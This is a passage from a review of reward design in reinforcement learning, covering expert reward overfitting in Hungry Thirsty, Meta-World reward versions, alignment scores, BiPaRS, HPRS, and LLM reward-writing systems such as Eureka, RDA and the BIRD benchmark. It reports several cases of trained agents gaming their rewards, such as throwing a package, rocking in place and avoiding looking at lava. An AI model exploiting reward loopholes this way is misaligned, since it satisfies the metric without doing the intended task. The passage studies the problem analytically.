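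These repeat runs also show how much luck affects such a search. When 5,196 rewards are each tested over ten runs, the best one ranks first partly by luck. One reward averaged 232,055 steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C in the first ten runs, but about 139,000 and 15,000 in thirty more. The gap shrank considerably but was still large. This random variation also pulls the correlations towards zero. The paper doesn't compare two batches of runs in the same context, which would show by how much.

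### Thirty experts, one hour each

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to solve Hungry Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 worked on a four-by-four one.

All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task metric, but 97% of the experts shaped the reward. They each tried about four rewards. One expert tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. When Booth and colleagues later tested both with DDQN, the first averaged 138,092 steps without hunger and the submitted one averaged 1,031. The submitted values were up to 150 times larger, and the DDQN settings stayed the same, so scale may explain much of the difference.

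To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward the experts had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted an expert's final choice as overfitted if one of the expert's discarded rewards beat it by 20,000 steps with any of these algorithms. By this measure, 15 of 22 experts (68%) had overfitted. The threshold is fairly low, at four steps per 200-step episode over 5,000 episodes, and an expert who had tried several rewards had several chances to cross it. When they averaged performance over the three algorithms instead, the figure fell to 11 of 24 (46%).

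Neither figure uses the algorithm and hyperparameters that the expert chose. The figures show that many experts discarded a reward that works better with other setups. The formal definition of overfitting also requires that the reward they kept was better in their own setup, which the figures do not show.

The other main result holds regardless of the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it performed as well on the task as the best policy for the plain metric. For 16 of the 30 experts (53%), the reward's best policy did worse in at least one layout of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the rewards passed this test, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The program chose a new layout at random for each agent, so an expert who trained only a few agents could easily have missed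 the hard layouts.

### Judging states one at a time

Most of the invalid rewards came from judging how good each state was in itself, and 83% of the experts made comments of this kind while working. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and quenching thirst mattered more than quenching hunger. That expert chose the reward [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1].

The algorithm adds up rewards over time, so under this ranking the agent can earn more by staying at the water than by going to eat. If it stays and keeps drinking, it earns 0.3 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid. Walking there earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. The agent can then eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, earning 10, but it loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The round trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, less than half of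 what it earns by staying. On average the trip earns even less, because the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again.

With the plain metric, staying at the water earns nothing and eating earns 1 per step, so the trip is always worthwhile. The expert's reward has the same flaw as the closeness reward that kept the corridor robot waiting in cell 9.

Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Noticing the problem didn't guarantee that an expert would avoid it. One expert remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. That expert's reward function still gave 0.5 for this state, and the function failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

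### When a benchmark changes its rewards

Reward overfitting also makes it harder to compare algorithms. If researchers tune a reward for their own algorithm and then run a competing algorithm on it, the comparison favors their own. Similarly, if they remove one component of their algorithm to test whether it helps, performance may fall only because they tuned the reward with that component in place.

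Benchmarks with ready-made rewards should reduce this problem, and most research relies on them, as Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. But the makers of a benchmark may change its rewards, as happened with Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or picking up an object. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-World+* that its original dense rewards, now called V1, reached about 1,200 per step when the arm succeeded at picking up and placing an object. The V2 rewards that later replaced them stayed between 0 and 10 on every task. Some researchers noticed the change. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021), for example, attributed the difference between its baseline results and the original ones to the new rewards. Others compared their results with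 published figures from the other version.

McLean and colleagues reran several algorithms with both versions, using ten random seeds. The table shows success rates, in percent, for three algorithms that learn ten tasks at once. The published figures come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

| Algorithm | Published | V1 rewards | V2 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
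| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

In the published figures, MOORE is 17 percentage points ahead of Soft Modularization. When both use the same rewards, Soft Modularization leads by 10 points on V1 and about 2 on V2. The published figure for Soft Modularization is close to its V1 result, while the other two published figures are closer to the V2 results, so the published ranking came largely from comparing results from different reward versions.

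The three algorithms rank in the same order under V1 and V2, but the gaps between them are very different. PaCo trails Soft Modularization by 45 points under V1 and 11 under V2. On the full 50 tasks, MOORE and Soft Modularization swap places, but they are less than a point apart under either version. The rankings change less than in Hungry Thirsty, where the reordering was near-random, but this comparison covers three algorithms under two rewards, while Hungry Thirsty covers thousands of rewards under a few algorithms.

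McLean and colleagues attribute the improvement with V2 mainly to its rewards having a similar scale across tasks, which makes values easier for a network to predict. Their results for meta-learning, where an agent learns how to adapt quickly to new tasks, fit this explanation. The algorithm MAML did about equally well with both versions. It used a linear predictor, refitted at every update, which kept the training signal at a moderate size. Another algorithm, RL², used the same kind of predictor but also received the raw rewards as an input to its network, and it did much worse with V1. But V2 also changed the form of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

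### Do newer algorithms depend less on the reward?

Hungry Thirsty is a tiny task with four reward values to set, and the algorithms that Booth and colleagues tested date from 2017 or earlier. PPO is still widely used, but the others are less common now. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 test newer algorithms or larger tasks, but none repeats the ranking of thousands of rewards.

Some of these papers confirm that the choice of reward still matters a great deal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that PPO's success rate on one robot task ranged from 0% to 89% across eight rewards written by a language model. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) compares seven arguably sensible rewards for training teams of agents with a multi-agent version of PPO. Performance differed far more between the best and worst of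 these rewards than between seven ways of describing the goal to an algorithm that needs no reward. These experiments don't show whether the best reward for one algorithm would also be best for another.

*Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) comes closer to testing that. It ran soft actor-critic (SAC) on dense, sparse and "exploration-adverse" rewards, which penalize the agent for every action. On Pendulum, a standard task in which the agent swings up a pole, SAC did surprisingly well with the sparse reward but never reached the goal with the adverse one. Adding a separate exploration method made SAC robust across the rewards. A reward that is unusable for one algorithm can therefore be adequate for a slightly modified version of it.

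Other evidence suggests that a reward can carry over between algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics* (2026) found that DDPG, SAC and TD3 (a successor to DDPG) reached similar results with the same reward. These three algorithms are closely related, though, and PPO and A2C also agreed more than less similar pairs did in Hungry Thirsty. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) tested a greater change, with a program that learned extra rewards while training TD3 and then gave them to PPO. The extra rewards still sped up learning or improved final performance on several tasks, and they didn't seem to overfit to the hyperparameters. The versions that transferred well added to the task reward instead of replacing it. In *VRAIL* (2025), plain DQN succeeded in all five runs with a potential-based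 reward learned by another agent and in four of five without it, but a difference of one run is weak evidence.

Rewards are harder to carry over to a new task than to a new algorithm. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) searched for a reward based on generic events, then tested it on a puzzle not used in the search. Agents solved the puzzle in 4 of 20 runs with this reward and in none with three generic alternatives. They solved it in all 20 runs with an older reward that specified which events mattered in this puzzle.

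### Checking a reward before training

Designers can catch some mistakes without training an agent. Knox and colleagues turned their review into eight checks. Four of them can identify a definite fault:

- the reward includes shaping that has no guarantee of safety
- it ranks two episodes in the opposite order from nearly everyone
- it accepts more risk than people would
- it encourages a loophole that a trained agent has found

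The other four are warning signs, such as an outcome that the reward leaves out or counts twice. Tuning by trial and error is itself one of them, unless the designer is adjusting a separate shaping term or has learned something new about what the task requires. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers define the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a hyperparameter that helps a particular algorithm learn it. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight driving papers with shaped rewards, and none had made this separation.

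Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended the check on ranking into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did in an episode, and says which is better. The program then checks which trajectory in each pair has the higher return under the proposed reward. The score is Kendall's tau again:

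score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here P is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example in which a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0, and a crash earns −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than staying parked, though a person would probably stay parked. The four options make six pairs, and the reward ranks only this pair differently from the person, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Any crash penalty above 90 would raise the score to 1. But a perfect score covers only the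 comparisons the person made. With a penalty of 100, driving with a 5% chance of a crash would still be worth more than staying parked, and these four options don't test whether the person would agree.

The score doesn't change if the designer multiplies the reward by a positive number or adds potential-based shaping, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states and the task has no time limit. This is useful for checking whether a reward describes the task. But it also means that designers can't use the score to tell potentials that speed up learning from ones that slow it down, or to detect a reward that is too large for the learning rate. The score addresses the problem behind the 53% figure in Booth and colleagues' study more directly than the one behind the 68% figure.

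Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners, again in Hungry Thirsty. The participants saw 12 trajectories in order of preference, then repeatedly chose between two rewards. A choice counted as correct if the reward led to better agents on average across three related algorithms and a range of hyperparameters. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart comparing the two rankings. Their average rating of mental workload fell from 3.2 to below 2 on a seven-point scale.

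The preferences in this study came from the same task metric that determined which reward was better. Participants therefore had a consistent ranking that exactly matched the goal, which a real expert may not be able to supply. Participants also only had to choose between finished rewards.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, ran a harder test in which eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. This time the preferences came from one of the researchers, who had watched pairs of videos and picked the better landing in each. All participants could see the return that their weights gave each trajectory, but only six also saw the score, which measures how well those returns match the researcher's choices. Agents trained with SAC on these six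 participants' final rewards reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

The difference was only narrowly statistically significant, and the groups were tiny. The standard error for the group without the score was 20 percentage points, the same as its average. With five people, that means one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did, so one more successful reward would have doubled the average. The score also saved little labour, as participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

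Muslimani and colleagues therefore tried to have a program choose the weights. The score changes only when a pair switches order, so it gives the program no gradient to follow. Their Soft-TAC method replaces each agreement or disagreement with a smooth function of the difference between the two returns, then adjusts the reward to raise the average. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with weights learned from one person's 148 comparisons landed successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for a standard preference-learning method, though this difference could be due to chance. Agents trained with the game's built-in reward, which its designers wrote by hand, landed successfully every time.

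*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) replaces the hand-designed reward with several tests that the designer writes. Each test judges a whole trajectory on one objective, and a program learns a return function from the results. The designer doesn't have to set weights or decide how good each state is, which is where most of the experts in Hungry Thirsty went wrong. In the paper's experiments, agents trained this way matched or outperformed agents trained with ordinary rewards.

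## Can reward design be automated?

A program can take over the practitioners' trial and error, but it needs an exact statement of what makes one reward better than another.

### The reward design problem

In 2009, Singh and colleagues distinguished the reward from the task metric, which they called "fitness". In the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the problem is to find

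R* ∈ arg max E[F(A_M(R))].

Here R is a candidate reward, and A_M(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm A produces by training on R in the environment M. F is the task metric, and E averages over the randomness in training. The best reward is the one whose trained policy scores highest on F, on average.

Because A and M are part of the formula, its result can change with the algorithm, the settings or the environment. Booth and colleagues likewise found that their rankings of rewards changed between learning contexts. If A always found the best policy, +1 for reaching cell 10 would be as good as any other reward in the corridor. Dense rewards are useful only because real algorithms don't always find the best policy.

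Searching for a good reward also takes a lot of computation. Scoring a single reward takes a full training run, or several if results vary by chance. Singh and colleagues tried every reward on a coarse grid of values, in a task that involved hunger and thirst. Four numbers with nine possible values each give 6,561 combinations, and the eight weights of the Lunar Lander reward would give about 43 million. Later methods therefore narrow the search. Some adjust the weights of terms that a designer has already written, some derive the reward from a list of requirements, and some ask a language model for plausible candidates.

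### Learning the weights during training

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, assume that the designer has a shaping term f but doesn't know how far to trust it. Their method, BiPaRS, trains the agent on

r(s, a) + z(s, a) × f(s, a),

where r is the task reward and z is a weight that can differ for every state and action. Two levels of learning alternate. In the inner loop, the policy learns to maximise the combined reward. In the outer loop, the program adjusts z to increase the task reward alone.

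To adjust z, the program has to estimate how a different weight would have changed the policy. One version of BiPaRS does this by differentiating through the latest policy update. If f gives a positive reward for some action, a larger weight would have pushed the policy further towards that action. The program raises the weight if this increases the task reward, and lowers it, below zero if necessary, if this reduces the task reward. A second version also tracks the effect of the weights on earlier updates. A third gives the policy the weights as an input, so the program can calculate directly how the policy responds to them.

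Hu and colleagues tested this on a cart that has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps. The only task reward was −1 for dropping the pole. They first added a helpful shaping term, which gave the agent 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction of the lean. Plain shaping with a fixed weight of 1 worked about as well as BiPaRS. They then reversed the term, so that the agent lost 0.1 whenever the pole became more upright. Plain shaping did badly throughout training. With continuous actions, the two BiPaRS variants that differentiate through updates reached about 180 steps, close to PPO without shaping. Their weights had turned negative, which made the penalty a reward.

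Learning one weight for the whole shaping term is much simpler than learning a separate weight for each state and action, and it was faster in both tests. The separate weights helped only when Hu and colleagues made the shaping term helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left.

BiPaRS removes some guesswork about weights, but it doesn't create the shaping term, and its outer loop needs task reward to learn from. In the pole task, that reward comes early and often because an untrained agent soon drops the pole and receives the −1. In the corridor, the outer loop would have nothing to learn from until the robot first reached cell 10, which is the problem shaping was supposed to solve. BiPaRS also changes the reward while the agent is learning from it. Bahrpeyma lists as unresolved the relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stable the learner remains.

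### Deriving a reward from ranked requirements

A designer may find it easier to rank requirements than to assign them weights. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) sorts requirements into three classes, with safety first, then the target, then comfort. For a car on a track, the safety requirement is to avoid the walls and the target is to complete a lap. Five comfort requirements cover keeping to the centre, minimum speed, maximum speed, gentle steering and smooth control.

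Each requirement receives a score between 0 and 1 in every state. Safety scores are either 0 or 1, while the others fall gradually as the violation grows. The program multiplies each score by the scores of all the requirements in higher classes, then adds the results to get a potential. Halfway round the track, with no collision and comfort scores that add up to 4.5, the potential is

1 + (1 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5 × 4.5) = 3.75.

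The reward for a step is the change in this potential, plus 1 for reaching the target. If the car hits a wall, its safety score drops to 0, which also reduces the other terms to 0, so the car loses 3.75 at once. Comfort has almost no effect at the start of the lap because the program multiplies it by progress.

Berducci and colleagues trained ten agents per reward on each of eight simulated tasks and tested each agent in 50 episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes that met both the safety and target requirements. "Equal weights" means the reward is the unweighted sum of the scores for each requirement.

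| Task | Hand-designed reward | Equal weights | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole with an obstacle | 78 | 90 | 87 |
| Lunar lander with an obstacle | 72 | 91 | 91 |
| Two-legged walker, flat ground | 99 | 40 | 96 |
| Two-legged walker, holes and obstacles | 29 | 3 | 85 |
| Driving alone | 74 | 69 | 73 |
| Following another car | 97 | 73 | 99 |
| Four-legged robot | 96 | 73 | 90 |
| Humanoid | 99 | 0 | 74 |

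HPRS did better than the hand-designed reward on four tasks and worse on four, with one large gain and one large loss. HPRS was much more reliable than adding up scores. Fixed weights were also fragile. When Berducci and colleagues halved the weight for each lower class, the four-legged robot's success rate fell from 73% to 7%.

The designer no longer sets weights, but other choices have the same effect. Each requirement needs a threshold, such as the largest steering angle that counts as comfortable. The scores within a class add up, so splitting one comfort requirement into two similar ones roughly doubles its influence. Ranking the classes doesn't resolve conflicts within them. With the comfort requirements included, the lone car stayed below the maximum speed 99% of the time, up from 36%, but above the minimum speed only 48% of the time, down from 89%. Berducci and colleagues tested up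 to seven requirements and consider handling more conflicting requirements an open problem.

They also prove that their shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The task reward depends only on reaching the target, so a smooth lap and a jerky one should be equally good. Yet adding comfort requirements raised the share of time that the walker on flat ground kept its body at a comfortable angle from 33% to 80%. This may be partly because the proof assumes no discounting, whereas the walker trained with a discount factor of 0.99. With that discount factor, rewarding the plain change in potential gives the agent an extra 0.01 times the potential on each step, as explained earlier, which is a small but steady reward for comfort.

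### Asking a language model for the reward

BiPaRS needs a shaping term and HPRS needs measurable requirements. A language model can write a reward function from a description of the task. The best-known system of this kind comes from *Eureka* (2023) by Ma, Liang and colleagues, who tested it on 29 tasks with ten simulated robots. It works as follows:

1. The program gives a language model the task description and the environment's source code.
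2. The model writes a batch of reward functions in Python.
3. The program trains a policy on each function and scores the policies with the task metric.
4. It shows the model the best function, its score, and a summary of how each term changed during training.
5. The model writes a new batch, and the loop repeats. At the end, the program returns the best reward from any round.

The batches matter because a single attempt may not run. If one candidate in ten is good, a batch of 16 contains at least one good candidate 81% of the time. A search with five rounds of 16 candidates needs 80 training runs. Ma and colleagues left task-specific design hints out of the prompt because someone would have to write new ones for every task.

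Revising the reward to fix one fault can create another. In the *Minecraft* system described earlier, Li and colleagues found that the agent kept dying in lava while it searched for diamonds. The language model added a penalty for keeping lava in view. The agent then looked up or down to avoid seeing it, and stopped exploring. After a further revision restricted how far the agent could tilt its view, it learned to turn left or right and carry on searching.

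Eureka's feedback consists of numbers, which may not show that a policy has succeeded in an unintended way. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian et al., 2026) gives the example of a humanoid that should walk up to a package and push it to a target. With a Eureka reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target, and the task metric counted this as a success.

The RDA system adds a model that can interpret images. It first divides the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the package. After each policy has trained, the model processes frames from several episodes, scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, and generates a description of what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward with the best average score, then revises the subtasks and the reward code. In one round, the humanoid was pushing the package with its torso. RDA rewrote the subtask to require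 continuous contact with both hands and multiplied the reward for moving the package by a measure of that contact.

### The usual advice in the prompt

RDA's prompts contain the familiar rules of thumb. They call for rewards that "encourage continuous progress toward success", with a large one-time reward at the end. The model must scale each term to between 0 and 1 (it can use functions such as exp and tanh), multiply it by an explicit weight, and add up the results. The prompts include no instructions for choosing the weights or the widths of the curves.

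In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to pick up a charger and plug it in. The model wrote seven terms for approaching, gripping and aligning the charger, with weights that add up to 6.8, and gave success a weight of 8. The code adds all eight terms on every step, although the prompt specified a one-time reward for success. If the episode continues after success, the reward is sound, because the robot earns up to 14.8 per step once the charger is plugged in. If the episode ended at success, the robot would have the same reason to stall as in cell 9 of the corridor, because it could earn up to about 6.6 per step by holding the charger just outside the socket, and after three steps it would have earned more than by plugging it in.

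Lee and colleagues used the learning algorithm SAC for all their comparisons, with three random seeds per task. On 12 tabletop tasks, the success rate was 90% with RDA, 87% with Eureka, 74% with the benchmark's own dense rewards and 17% with sparse ones. On four humanoid tasks, it was 42% with RDA, slightly higher with Eureka and 8% with human-designed rewards. Policies trained with RDA followed the instructions on these tasks much better than those trained with Eureka, scoring 0.70 against 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1.

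However, another image-reading model produced the instruction score. RDA selects rewards using a model's assessment of images, and Eureka selects them by success rate, so each system did best on the kind of measure used in its own search. The package example makes the gain in following instructions plausible, but human ratings would be better evidence.

More search also improved results. On two of the tasks, raising the number of candidates per round from one to eight increased the average success rate from 20% to 100%. But it didn't remove every problem. In a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball consistently discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it.

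### Comparing the methods under the same conditions

Papers on automated reward design use different language models, learning algorithms and tasks, so their results are hard to compare. To address this, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD in October 2026, a benchmark that implements 14 published methods as different settings of one shared loop. The researchers compared six of these methods (Eureka, RDA, REvolve, RF-Agent, R\* and CARD).

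| Method | How it searches |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best reward from the last round |
| RDA | Does the same, but a model judges images of the behaviour |
| REvolve | Keeps several groups of rewards and mutates or combines them |
| RF-Agent | Builds a tree of past rewards and returns to promising branches |
| R\* | Swaps terms between rewards and refits their numerical values |
| CARD | Trains one reward per round, after checking that it ranks past successes above failures |

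The comparison covered 21 simulated robot tasks from four collections, ranging from pressing a button to feeding a patient and making a humanoid walk. One language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote all the rewards. Each search trained eight candidates in each of five rounds, except CARD, which trained four policies in total.

REvolve did best on three of the four collections and came behind RDA on the humanoid tasks. No other method was consistently better than the rest. CARD did worse, as expected with about a tenth of the training, but by less than that difference would suggest.

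### Thirty design choices

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied. They used nine tasks and five random seeds. Only four choices clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training where it earned the highest return under its own reward, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
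- ranking candidates by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its conversation

None of these is a rule about what a reward should contain. The first, which helped most clearly, only changes which version of the policy the program keeps. With 30 choices and 95% intervals, we would expect roughly one useless choice to look helpful by chance.

The four did not include putting reward-engineering tips in the prompt, or showing the model the environment's source code, a list of subtasks, or separate feedback on each reward term. The usual advice could still be right, since a capable language model has probably seen it many times already and repeating it may add little. Effects also varied widely between tasks, so the test can't rule out a modest benefit. But if written advice were close to a complete method, adding it to the prompt should have made a clearer difference.

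### What changes from round to round?

Extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights, not the structure. RF-Agent includes measures to counter this.

A separate experiment with Eureka divided 16 candidates between rounds in different ways, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The arrangement made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three, which included inserting a peg and picking up an object, the single round did worst, so feedback from earlier attempts helped. With 80 candidates, starting with large batches and shrinking them worked no better than the reverse.

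The researchers also measured how far the generated rewards were from the ones supplied with the benchmarks, which the language model never saw. They used a distance called EPIC, which first removes any difference due to potential-based shaping and then calculates

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a sample of steps. Identical rewards have a distance of 0 and uncorrelated ones about 0.7. On the robot-arm tasks, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were at about 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Random rewards were at 0.65.

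In later rounds, the rewards' average distance on those tasks rose slightly for every method. Across 40 combinations of method and task, it rose significantly in ten and fell significantly in one. Distance also had almost no correlation with how well the trained policy scored.

This makes sense if the first round's rewards already describe the task fairly well and later rounds make them easier to learn from. Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, EPIC ignores potential-based shaping and reward scale, so it can miss differences that affect learning speed. The researchers also checked whether each of roughly 600 candidates gave an expert demonstration a higher return than a random policy, and none failed. This too suggests that the generated rewards describe the task reasonably well.

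### Two simple recipes

To see whether simple choices could add up to a better method, the researchers started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks. The final one, ERA-U, added five things to RDA:

- The language model describes its design before it writes the code.
- The program keeps the policy from its best point in training.
- The judge gives a continuous score.
- The judge sees the robot's state as well as the images.
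- The program replaces the current reward only if a new one beats it.

On the four development tasks, ERA-U's success rate was 21 percentage points higher than RDA's. The researchers then made a second recipe, ERA-S, by ranking candidates with the benchmark's reward or success signal instead of the judge.

Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. They kept these places when the researchers left out every task used during development, so the result isn't just overfitting to those tasks. ERA-U is more surprising because it outranked all the published methods without access to the benchmark's score.

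It is less clear which ingredient caused the improvement. The configuration just before ERA-U was only one percentage point better than RDA. The last step made three changes at once, keeping the best policy, no longer ending training runs early, and raising the number of runs to 40. Published methods, rather than the recipes, had the highest average score on seven of the 20 tasks that separated the methods.

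### High scores and strange behaviour

A search can only select for what its metric measures. Two of the BIRD paper's authors rated 257 clips of trained policies, without knowing which method had produced each one, on whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally.

The humanoid results were the worst. Of 67 policies for walking and crawling, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. That reward was partly at fault. The researchers wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well. In another task, a robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

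Two raters who know the project are a small, unrepresentative panel, and they agreed less about naturalness than about completion. But few people would accept rocking in place as walking, so the negative result doesn't depend much on who the raters were.

A model's judgement isn't yet a dependable replacement for the metric. Human ratings of completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores on the robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 for helping patients and 0.26 for the humanoid. Contact force and exact speed are hard to judge by eye. The model that judged the images was about as accurate as people on poor policies, but on high-scoring ones its ratings differed from the benchmark by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The model is therefore least reliable when a search uses it to choose between good policies.

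### A repeatable procedure for one setting

These systems have arguably automated reward design. The same program can work through 21 tasks without anyone adjusting a reward by hand, and on Lee and colleagues' tasks, the rewards found by search outperformed human-written ones. If the designer only wants a trained robot, it may not matter that the reward suits a single learning context, because the search also produces the policy.

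The procedure depends on a task metric the designer can trust. Such a metric is realistic for pressing a button, where a program can check the result exactly. It is much harder to write one for walking naturally or caring for a patient, because doing so raises many of the same difficulties as writing a good reward. The procedure also needs many training runs. In BIRD, one search on a humanoid task took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and few designers could train a physical robot from scratch 40 times.

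Automated reward design produces a reward for one task and one learner. The BIRD experiments used a fixed learning algorithm for each collection of tasks, so they don't show whether a winning reward would also work with another algorithm. For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers chose a modest learner, PPO with standard settings, because a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward. A better learner can therefore sometimes replace a better reward. But on the humanoid tasks, where they used a stronger learner, none of the methods produced policies that were consistently successful and natural.

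When reward design is automated, people still have to design the search procedure, and they have done this by trial and error too. ERA-U was the last of 24 attempts, and the researchers used their judgement to choose which versions to build on. Most of the design choices they tested, including several of their own that they had expected to help, brought no consistent benefit across tasks and methods.
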